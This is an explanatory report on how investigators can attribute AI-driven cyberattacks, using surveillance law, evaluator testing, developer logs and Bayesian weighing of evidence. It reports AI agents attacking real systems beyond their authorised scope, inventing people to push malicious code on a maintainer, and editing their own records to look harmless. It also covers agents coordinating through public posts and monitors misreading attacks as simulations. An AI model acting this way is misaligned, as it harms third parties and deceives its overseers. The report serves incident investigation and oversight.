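The Brennan Center calculates that collection under Section 702 of FISA can continue until 17 March 2027. In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA asked the US Congress to restore the section. *The restoration of FISA Section 702* reports that, as of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to do so through the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil society groups oppose that route because it would leave too little time for debate. A separate Senate bill would extend the section for four years but repeal the wider definition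 of a provider. Many hosted AI services would probably still fall within the two older categories of provider.

If Congress does not renew Section 702, agencies will generally have to apply to the FISA court for each target under another part of the law, and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the account or line they want to monitor. That would be hard early in an AI investigation, when an agency may have an account name and a suspicious prompt but no idea who the person typing works for. Agencies could collect less without Section 702, but they could still collect abroad by other means.

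### The price of secret evidence

The best reason to involve intelligence agencies is that they can collect evidence abroad, for example by intercepting a foreign government's calls, which a developer or hospital cannot do. KIOS reports the US government's claim that Section 702 contributes to over 60% of the president's daily briefing. That figure suggests how much officials value access to providers, though it is not specific to AI incidents. Agencies also have cleared staff and secure facilities, which would be useful for handling transcripts full of working attack methods or a recovered copy of a dangerous model. But agencies lose secrets too, as the 2013 leaks from the NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ showed.

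Secrecy is also the main weakness of their evidence. In January 2017, the US government published a finding that Russia had interfered in the 2016 presidential election. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, a law review article, presumes that the details of the attribution were in the classified version. Members of Congress received a secret briefing. The public could read the confidence level but not test it. Mueller points out that there is no internationally recognised forensic process for attribution, and that many claims rely on limited evidence and the claimant's reputation.

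An accused government can exploit the secrecy of classified evidence. When NATO blamed China for an attack known as Hafnium, a Chinese spokesperson said that the American technical details did not form "a complete chain of evidence", according to ORF America. The objection was self-serving, but a neutral country with no access to the classified evidence could not have refuted it. After an AI incident, the accused government could also say that the model had acted without instructions or that somebody had stolen it. To answer, an agency might have to reveal an intercept of someone giving orders, and the people it was listening to would then change how they communicated.

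Rid and Buchanan favour publishing more than agencies usually do. They compare a 2012 speech in which the US defence secretary hinted that Iran was responsible for an attack on a Saudi oil company with the 2014 indictment of the Chinese officers. The indictment named victims and described stolen files, which made the accusation more credible even though it gave few forensic details. Publishing also lets other researchers improve the analysis and helps potential victims defend themselves. However, it can leave the agency unable to keep watching the attacker. When the security company Kaspersky exposed an operation called Careto in 2014, the operators dismantled it within an hour.

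Surveillance also affects people who have nothing to do with an attack. When agencies collect a foreigner's communications, they also collect messages from Americans in contact with that person, and analysts can later search for the Americans by name. In testimony to Congress, Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center counted more than 13,000 known searches for Americans' information in 2024. She also criticised the range of companies the government could compel after the 2024 change. The digital rights group EFF argues that AI prompts deserve the same protection as letters, and that the government should need a warrant to read them. A warrant rule for searches under Section 702 would protect Americans, but not the foreign doctors who use an American chatbot to summarise patients' notes.

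Access to more sources doesn't guarantee a better judgement. Rid and Buchanan warn that analysts may read ambiguous evidence as confirming what their superiors expect. Before OpenAI came forward in July 2026, an American agency that relied on geopolitical context and the unusual scale of the attack on Hugging Face could have wrongly accused China. If it had kept its evidence secret, outsiders would have struggled to find the mistake.

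## What government AI institutes and contract evaluators learn from testing

Government AI institutes and contract evaluators specialise in studying how particular models behave. Intercepted calls reveal little about this, though they may identify the people behind an attack. A developer lets the testers use a specific version of a model, often before release and sometimes with its safeguards switched off. The testers choose the task, tools and time limit, and can record everything the model reads, writes and does.

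Their results give investigators a baseline record of how the model behaves in known conditions. In the hospital case, the police could ask whether the suspected model can navigate a network without help, and whether it has ever stopped servers that nobody told it to touch. Like reruns, the answers would make the model's involvement more or less plausible but would not show what it did that Saturday.

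### Could the model have done it?

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test so far. The test simulates a company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

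If somebody broke into a similar network, investigators would have some reason to suspect either Astra model before Sol. But Sol's failures would not rule it out, because AISI describes its test results as minimum capabilities. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's warning that better surrounding software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve those results.

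The test conditions also differed from those in most companies. No security staff monitored the network, some standard Windows protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

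The same article describes an AI-assisted attack that had disabled many online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions the week before. The government had not said who was responsible. A test that was in the news at the same time provides no evidence about which model the attacker used.

Institutes can also test open-weight models without the developer's permission. AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An attack that required a hosted model in January might therefore be possible with a downloaded one by August. After that, the difficulty of the attack would no longer help investigators tell which kind of model was used.

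### How likely was it to do it?

A model that can carry out an attack may rarely do so unless asked. On 28 September AISI reported testing whether OpenAI's models would attack targets outside the scope of a security test. The targets were simulated, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

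Suppose investigators knew only that either Astra or Sol had carried out such an attack on its own initiative. If equal numbers of agents were running on each model in similar conditions, the probability that Astra was responsible would be about 82%, based on AISI's rates (29.2 ÷ 35.5). If ten times as many agents were running on Sol, the probability would fall to about 32%. Only OpenAI would know how many agents were running on each model.

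OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a commentary on the launch by the software security company Socket, OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI's system card for Astra also reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. AISI and OpenAI could both be right, because they gave the models different tasks. But an investigator who had read only OpenAI's figures would have suspected the wrong model in AISI's simulation.

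Test results also depend on the instructions an agent receives. After AISI rewrote the prompt to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person might firmly refuse a customer's agent, so AISI's 29.2% figure could be a poor guide to how that agent would behave.

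AISI considers simulation awareness the study's main limitation, since Astra may have behaved differently after detecting signs that its surroundings were simulated. Those signs are difficult to hide. When AISI ran the OpenClaw assistant in an isolated test environment in April, the assistant identified the organisation running it despite AISI's initial countermeasures. A model that detects a test may behave better because its actions appear to be watched, or worse because they appear to harm no one. Testers can't correct the rate for this effect without knowing its direction.

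Short tests also miss behaviour that appears only over long periods of use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model emerged only during monitored use by the company's staff. Records of that use may give investigators a better baseline than the formal tests, but the developer holds those records.

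### AISI's agents on the live internet

In July AISI had an incident of its own while comparing two simulated networks. It set agents a hacking challenge on each network, using seven models and 122 runs in total. It had switched off the developers' classifiers and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

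In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's volunteer maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being alert.

Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included an unsanctioned action (21%), compared with one of Sol's 35 (3%) and none of the 44 runs with other models. These rates are not a reliable baseline because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with accounts they could reuse, and later agents found them. Sol used an access key that another company's agent had left in public, according to OpenAI (2026). Without the earlier agents, some of the later ones might have stayed within bounds.

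AISI's own mistakes make the rates harder to interpret. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable within the permitted scope. The error doesn't explain all the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people online, but according to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as off limits.

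AISI nevertheless had much better evidence than investigators usually get. It had the transcripts, knew which models it was running, and had written the instructions. The transcripts were especially valuable because one agent, when challenged in public, had edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Someone who saw only the edited version could have mistaken the agent for an ordinary contributor.

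Even so, AISI could not say when the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people. On 23 October, almost three months after the incident, the institute published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had attacked.

AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when a general monitoring tool flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymising network. Staff stopped the runs within an hour. Later that day the institute disabled access to the models for all its users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. OpenAI says AISI told it on 3 August, the day before both organisations published their accounts. AISI contacted the software platform GitHub and other affected parties itself. It also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5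 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Break-ins during a contractor's tests

Anthropic began looking for break-ins by its own models on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face. It found three by the following day. In each case, Claude had been working on a challenge built by Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

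Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which models attacked real systems during tests. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used a security company's leaked credentials to get further into that company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

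Anthropic contacted Irregular and the three companies on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. By the time of publication it had reached only two of the companies, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The earliest of the three incidents was in April.

On 29 July, two days after Anthropic's notice, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also attacked a real website during a test. Again, the fictional target's name matched a real domain. The descriptions are so similar that both developers' models may have attempted the same challenge, but neither account is detailed enough to establish whether they did.

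Irregular also told OpenAI of related incidents in the same environment with models from other developers, which OpenAI does not name. Meta has disclosed incidents involving its coding model, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, but that does not show that they happened at Irregular.

| Test | Who had records | Who noticed | Who told those affected | First published |
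|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's challenge | AISI | AISI, within three days | AISI | 4 August |
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | Anthropic and Irregular | Anthropic, months later | Anthropic | 30 July |
| OpenAI's model at Irregular | Irregular | Irregular | OpenAI does not say | 4 August |

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, but it missed a set of runs that also had access. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while collecting records for METR, and found a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to read, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This result is reassuring, but it depends on Claude recognising misconduct by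 other versions of Claude. When Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's written reasoning led them to classify the attack as a simulation.

Anthropic also revised its description of the damage and its explanation of the cause. In July it said that Opus 4.7 had gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. It later said that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In July Anthropic also called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. It now says that it relied too heavily on Claude's statements about what it believed.

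Anthropic changed its mind partly because of reruns in which its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and altered the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the challenge, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

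The research model stopped attacking in the original run, but when Anthropic restarted it from points in the same transcript, it usually continued. Investigators who had only the reruns would have wrongly concluded that it had probably continued in the original run too.

It would also have been a mistake to treat a clean result on a different test as evidence of good behaviour in general. AISI had tested whether Anthropic's models would continue an attempt already under way to sabotage AI safety research. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases. Opus 4.7 never did, yet in Irregular's challenge it recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway.

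### Testers who investigate themselves

In each of these incidents, the organisation with the best records had also helped to cause the problem, and it then investigated its own work. AISI chose to allow internet access and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Irregular supplied an environment that should have been closed to the internet.

A tester in this position has an interest in blaming the model, because otherwise people will ask why the tester left the connection open, while a developer would rather blame the connection. Anthropic's July explanation fitted this pattern, although the company also said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. These opposing interests can help investigators if both sides keep records, since each has a reason to point out what the other left out. But Irregular's customers are the developers, so it may hesitate to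 criticise them. Irregular continued to test OpenAI's models, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a study of the new model's hacking ability, came out in September.

AISI doesn't depend on developers for its income, but it needs their permission to test closed models. It also has a reason to make its findings sound important, because alarming discoveries justify its work. In its incident report, AISI describes an accident favourably, as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". It also lists its own errors frankly, including its failure to reconsider internet access as models became more capable, which makes the rest of the account easier to believe. It would still be better for someone else to check the figure of 19 unsanctioned actions, since AISI decided what counted as one.

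AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR, initially for eight weeks. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows staff to share confidential information. These terms are much broader than those METR accepted for its first six days at OpenAI. But one small non-profit would then be the main outside check on two developers and a government institute. If METR made a mistake, few other outsiders would have seen enough of the records to notice.

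### No right to the logs

AISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers for access to their closed models before release. It signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began working with Microsoft in May 2026. It is not a regulator and cannot approve or ban a model. Voluntary agreements also do not give it the legal power to demand a customer's logs from a developer or to enter a laboratory after an incident.

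Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a standards agency that does not regulate AI developers. CAISI worked with AISI on a joint test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* discusses using AI tools to find cheating and other problems in transcripts. This skill would be just as useful after an incident, but it does not give CAISI a right to obtain the transcripts.

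Evaluators can also lose voluntary access. In September 2026 there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. AISI said in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. If investigators had suspected that the model was involved in an attack on a British hospital that month, AISI would have had no tests of it to compare with the hospital's evidence.

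On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list all the models being tested, and he acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent such arrangements are. Ministers have never confirmed a wider loss of access, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express). The December results show that AISI received a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

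AISI may be able to combine its results with secret intelligence through the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ and helped review the design of Zero Energy. The centre could, for example, compare an agent's behaviour in a test with traffic from a real attack. That comparison would probably be classified, so the public could not check it.

Narayan also announced plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the changes would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and ensure that serious incidents "can be properly reviewed". A power to review could eventually include access to developers' records, but the announcement contained no such commitment.

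Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said that the safeguards promised by the UK's AI minister contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that even the reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. In that case, a hospital might have to report an attack, while the company whose model carried it out might not.

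## How the sources combine in different kinds of incident

The evidence that would settle a case depends on what happened, which investigators do not know at the start. The table covers each of the five explanations for the hospital attack.

| Explanation | Decisive evidence | Likely holder | Useful corroboration | Unknown if the holder refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer misuse | Instructions and tool calls in one account that match the victim's logs | The developer that hosts the model | Session files on the attacker's machine, payment records, intercepted messages | Which account gave the orders |
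| Agent exceeded its instructions | The full transcript, including the original task, and network records from where the agent ran | Whoever ran the agent: a developer, a tester or a customer | The victim's logs, traces on public websites, reruns | Whether anyone ordered the attack |
| Stolen weights | A recovered copy that matches the original, or a record of the theft | Police or an agency for the copy; the developer for the original and its network records | Intercepted conversations about running the model | Whether a theft took place |
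| Open-weight model | The model file and transcripts on the machine that ran it | The attacker | The victim's logs, requests that hosted models refused | Who gave the orders, and often which model ran |
| Another developer's model | That developer's account records | The other developer, perhaps abroad | Logs from the agent software, timing and style | Whose model it was |

### Models that anyone can download

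Under most of these explanations, at least one company should have relevant records that investigators can request. But the developer of an open-weight model has no usage logs to give them.

When an incident involves an open-weight model, a hosting company may have logs even if the developer does not. Companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI run these models for paying customers, and Chocron and colleagues point out that these companies link each request to an account, as a developer would. Investigators should therefore find out where the model ran before they give up on logs.

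If the model ran on the attacker's own hardware, investigators mostly depend on the attacker's mistakes. *BOSSAI* is security company Acronis' own account of the campaign whose operator left his server exposed. He worked from Taiwan and ran "abliterated" models, which are copies altered to no longer refuse requests. The files on the server showed what each of his 12 agents was for, but Acronis still could not tell whether he worked for anyone, or wanted anything beyond breaking into as many organisations as possible.

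He had also used commercial models to build his infrastructure. Several of them refused to carry out attacks after requesting proof that his plans were legal. Any company that hosted those models may have his account details and a description of his plans, even though its model did not carry out the attacks. Police looking for the hospital's attacker should ask developers about refused requests as well as completed ones.

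One advantage of an open-weight model is that investigators who recover the model file can download the original and compare the two without the developer's help. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include this comparison among their methods but warn that it does not automatically prove what caused the harm.

Sometimes the victim has the machine that ran the model. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group, of installing an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had already broken into. This would have given the group free computing power and avoided the monitoring that comes with a commercial service, but it would also have left the model on computers that the victim rented. A victim that copied those disks before wiping them might have both the model file and the transcripts, which a developer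 would normally hold. However, some of the group's earlier intrusions went unnoticed for more than a year, long enough for the useful logs to disappear.

One attack can also use more than one kind of model. In November 2026 Google described a system that combined leading models with locally run ones to find and exploit software flaws without human help. Google attributed it to Russian speakers because the code contained comments in Russian, but did not name a group or state (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The comments are weak evidence even of the operators' language, since a model can write comments in any language. One comment showed where to enter API keys, the codes that link requests to a customer's account. If investigators recovered the keys, the companies that issued them could look up the accounts.

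### Misleading accounts and public traces

The account that sent the instructions may belong to another victim. SecurityBrief US describes an intruder who entered an organisation's cloud systems with an exposed access token, switched on AI services there and requested more graphics hardware to run them. The provider's records would name the organisation as the customer, so investigators would need the organisation's login records to see that someone else had been using the account.

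When agents exceed their instructions, outsiders can sometimes identify the developer from the public traces the agents leave. In May 2026 somebody flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of malicious uploads. Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) blamed OpenAI's agents in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, working only from the uploaded packages and conversations with RubyGems and a related documentation site. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their name or author field. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the agents had also requested 49 of the same files as agents that had used a little-known German wiki as a message board.

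Willison (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the original report, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds the resemblance to the wiki agents the most convincing clue, because OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own. He is probably right. Anyone can type "oai" into a form, but to imitate the wiki agents, an impostor would have had to know what they were doing on an obscure wiki that did not make the news until September.

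OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, for what it called benign tasks. Its statement, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, does not mention the agents' attempt to steal users' access keys. Kitts and colleagues did not know whether that attempt had succeeded, and they did not have the agents' chain of thought to explain it. The public evidence showed whose agents they were, but not why they tried to steal the keys.

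People can also agree on the evidence but disagree about how to classify an incident. After the Hugging Face attack, the social scientist Hannes Cools rejected the idea that an agent had simply gone rogue. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said in The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026). The transcripts can show what OpenAI told its agents to do, but not how much blame OpenAI deserves for the conditions it created.

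### How far one report should change the odds

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives investigators a way to work out how much a new piece of evidence should change their minds. They take the probability they gave each explanation beforehand and multiply it by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true. Then they rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. In symbols, for an explanation H and evidence E:

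P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

P(H) is the starting probability, and P(H | E) is the probability after seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is the chance of the evidence if H is true, which statisticians call the likelihood. (US intelligence analysts use "likelihood" for the probability of the conclusion.) P(E) is the sum of P(E | H) × P(H) over all the explanations.

The numbers in this example are invented. Police suspect that one developer's closed model attacked the hospital. They initially assign a 60% probability to customer misuse, 20% to an agent that escaped from the developer's laboratory, and 20% to stolen weights. The developer searches its customer logs and reports no matching traffic.

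The police set the likelihood at 0.05 if a customer was responsible, because a careful developer would then rarely report no match. For an escaped agent they set it at 0.8, because some internal tests run through ordinary customer accounts and would produce a match. For stolen weights they set it at 0.9, to allow for an occasional false match with an innocent customer. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior probability gives 0.03 for misuse, 0.16 for escape and 0.18 for theft, a total of 0.37. Dividing each result by the total gives probabilities of about 8%, 43% and 49%.

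The police can now largely set customers aside, but they do not know whether the developer lost control of an agent or had its model weights stolen. A thief would be running the same model, so the result of a behavioural test may fit both explanations equally well. If it does, it would multiply both figures by the same number and leave their ratio at 8 to 9.

The police then obtain the developer's internal network records, which show a test machine connecting to the attacker's rented server at the same times the commands reached the hospital. The police would expect this match if an agent had escaped, and would rarely see it otherwise.

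| Explanation | Starting probability | Likelihood of "no matching traffic" | Probability after that report | Likelihood of matching network records | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped agent | 20% | 0.8 | 43% | 0.9 | 97% |
| Customer misuse | 60% | 0.05 | 8% | 0.01 | 0.2% |
| Stolen weights | 20% | 0.9 | 49% | 0.02 | 2% |

With evidence this strong, the starting figures matter less. A sceptic who began with 5% for an escaped agent, 75% for misuse and 20% for theft would still reach 90% for escape.

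The result is more sensitive to the likelihood of 0.02 for stolen weights. That figure could be too low, because a thief who had broken into the developer's network might also have launched the attack from there. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes a similar case that Google investigated, in which an attacker's AI agents worked from inside a victim's cloud systems and the traffic left from the victim's own addresses. If the police raised the figure to 0.2, the probability of an escaped agent would fall from 97% to 80%.

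Bayes' rule also only divides probability among the explanations on the list. Suppose the police had been less sure that the model was closed and had started by giving an open-weight model a 20% probability, reducing the other three explanations in proportion. If the model was open-weight, the developer would almost certainly find no matching customer traffic, so the police would set the likelihood of that result at 0.95. After the search found no match, an open-weight model would be the leading explanation at 39%, ahead of theft at 30%, escape at 26% and misuse at 5%. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend that investigators also consider the possibility that nobody attacked or tampered with the model and it caused harm while working as built.

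### A developer that misses or withholds a match

Suppose instead that this developer often fails to find matches, or finds them and doesn't disclose them. The police now think that if a customer misused the model, the chance that the developer would still report no matching traffic is 0.5 rather than 0.05. With everything else unchanged, the probabilities after the report are 25% for an escaped agent, 47% for misuse and 28% for stolen weights.

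The developer has made the same statement, but misuse is now the most likely explanation instead of the least likely. A report's value as evidence depends on whether the developer would have said something different if the facts had been different. If it would have reported no match whatever had happened, the police should give the report no weight.

The RubyGems case shows why 0.5 may not be too harsh. Willison points out that OpenAI had apparently never told RubyGems about its agents' attack, so either OpenAI could not find the attack in its logs or it knew and said nothing. First reports can also be incomplete. A week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Fortune reported that the company had updated its description of the incident to say its models had broken into accounts on four services.

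The police could test how often a developer misses a match by sending harmless but distinctive requests through a few accounts, then asking the developer to find them. This would be a fair test of the developer's search tools but a weaker test of its honesty, because a developer has no reason to hide harmless traffic. Chocron and colleagues' method for tracing agents has the same limitation, since it assumes that the developer handles requests faithfully.

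An admission is usually much stronger evidence than a denial. A developer has little reason to claim responsibility for an attack its agents did not carry out, so OpenAI's confirmation left little doubt about who had run the RubyGems agents. OpenAI's description of the agents' tasks as benign deserves less weight, because the company would probably prefer that description.

### Two reports from the same logs

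Suppose the police ask an auditor to check the careful developer's search. The auditor reads the same log file and also finds no matching traffic. If the customer's requests were missing from the file when the developer searched it, they were still missing when the auditor did. Given the developer's report, the auditor was therefore almost certain to find nothing under any of the three explanations. The likelihoods for the second report are all close to 1, and the probability of customer misuse stays at about 8%. Applying the first report's likelihoods again would wrongly cut it to about 0.5%.

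The auditor can still help by catching a careless search or a lie. If the police distrusted the developer and had put the probability of misuse at 47%, an honest auditor with access to the complete logs could bring that estimate back down towards 8%. METR's work on the Hugging Face attack helped in roughly this way, but METR's report and OpenAI's relied mainly on the same records.

Press coverage can make one source look like several. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off* and Ticong's article both describe UNC6508's use of an open-weight model, but they rely on the same Google report. Many outlets also reported Anthropic's attribution of GTG-1002 to China, but an AI policy specialist interviewed by Fox Business still wanted to know how Anthropic had identified the group.

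Investigations can be independent on one question and not on another. In September, Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) cited "six independent investigations" of OpenAI's agents. Some of the work in this field had a common starting point. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German researcher, gave his own AI agent data from the first report on the wiki and told it to search other sites for the same odd names and phrases. Within hours he was sharing sites that the report had not mentioned.

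His findings are new evidence of where the agents went, because each site has its own pages, but much weaker evidence of which company the agents belonged to. If the wiki report had blamed the wrong company, every match with its data would have repeated the mistake. The report's evidence was circumstantial. According to Fortune (2026), about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to the company. OpenAI's confirmation made the later matches much more convincing.

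Transluce, a non-profit research group, used a record from outside OpenAI. It studied thousands of requests that agents had sent through urlquery, a web security service, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*. The group found what it called strong evidence that OpenAI's agents had been trying to break into websites since March, and weaker evidence from November 2025. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) notes that OpenAI had not disclosed any suspicious activity that early. Transluce also found signs that the activity had continued into mid-September, after OpenAI had announced stricter controls.

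Because urlquery's records do not come from OpenAI, they can reveal activity that the company missed or left out. They are less independent as evidence of who ran the agents, because Transluce made that connection partly through similarities with a group of agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged. *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Transluce attributed two incidents to OpenAI's agents but left a third, at the University of New Mexico, unattributed.

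Two sources are independent if a mistake, a gap or a forgery in one would not make the same fault more likely in the other. This normally requires that different systems make the records and that no one person or agent can change both. Transcripts from agents that share a message board are not independent, because one agent's false claim can appear in hundreds of them. A secret intelligence report may not be independent of the developer's records either, if the agency collected its evidence from the developer's servers.

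In the hospital case, the police could compare the hospital's connection list, the rental firm's traffic records and the developer's network logs. Suppose each had a one-in-ten chance of wrongly showing the same connection at 23:14:07. The chance that all three were wrong would be one in a thousand if their errors were independent, but one in ten if the rental firm and the developer had both copied the entry from the hospital's list.

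## Legal powers to demand and preserve records

In the hospital case, the police can compare the rental firm's traffic records with the developer's logs only if both companies still have them and hand them over. A government may have up to four legal powers over this evidence: to be notified of an incident, to have records kept, to obtain those records, and to inspect or run the model.

Each power is of limited use on its own. A notification gives officials only the developer's account of what happened. A duty to keep transcripts does not let anyone else read them, and a right to obtain them does not help if the developer deletes them after 30 days and the demand arrives on day 40. Even investigators who have every transcript cannot do reruns without the model, as METR found at OpenAI.

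Most of these powers are new. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

### Reporting duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026.

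The act defines a serious incident by its results, which DLA Piper (2025) lists as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The hospital attack would qualify if a patient in a diverted ambulance were seriously harmed. A break-in at a software company is a less clear case. DLA Piper notes that the act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

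The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply, is more precise. It sets these deadlines, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
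| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Developers that sign the Code also agree to describe the chain of events and the inputs and outputs that led to the harm, as far as they know them, and to keep the information they gather for at least five years. This protects evidence of incidents the developer has recognised, but doesn't stop the developer from deleting the transcripts of an incident nobody has noticed.

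OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face well within the five-day limit. It went public on 21 July, the day after it realised that its agents were responsible, and officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before going public, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. On 23 July the Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's notification, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*.

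OpenAI did not file a formal report on the RubyGems attack or on the German-language wiki that its agents had used as a message board. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. OpenAI said it could not confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws at RubyGems. If that was true, it may have thought it had nothing to report. The AI Office learned of the RubyGems attack only after outside researchers had found it.

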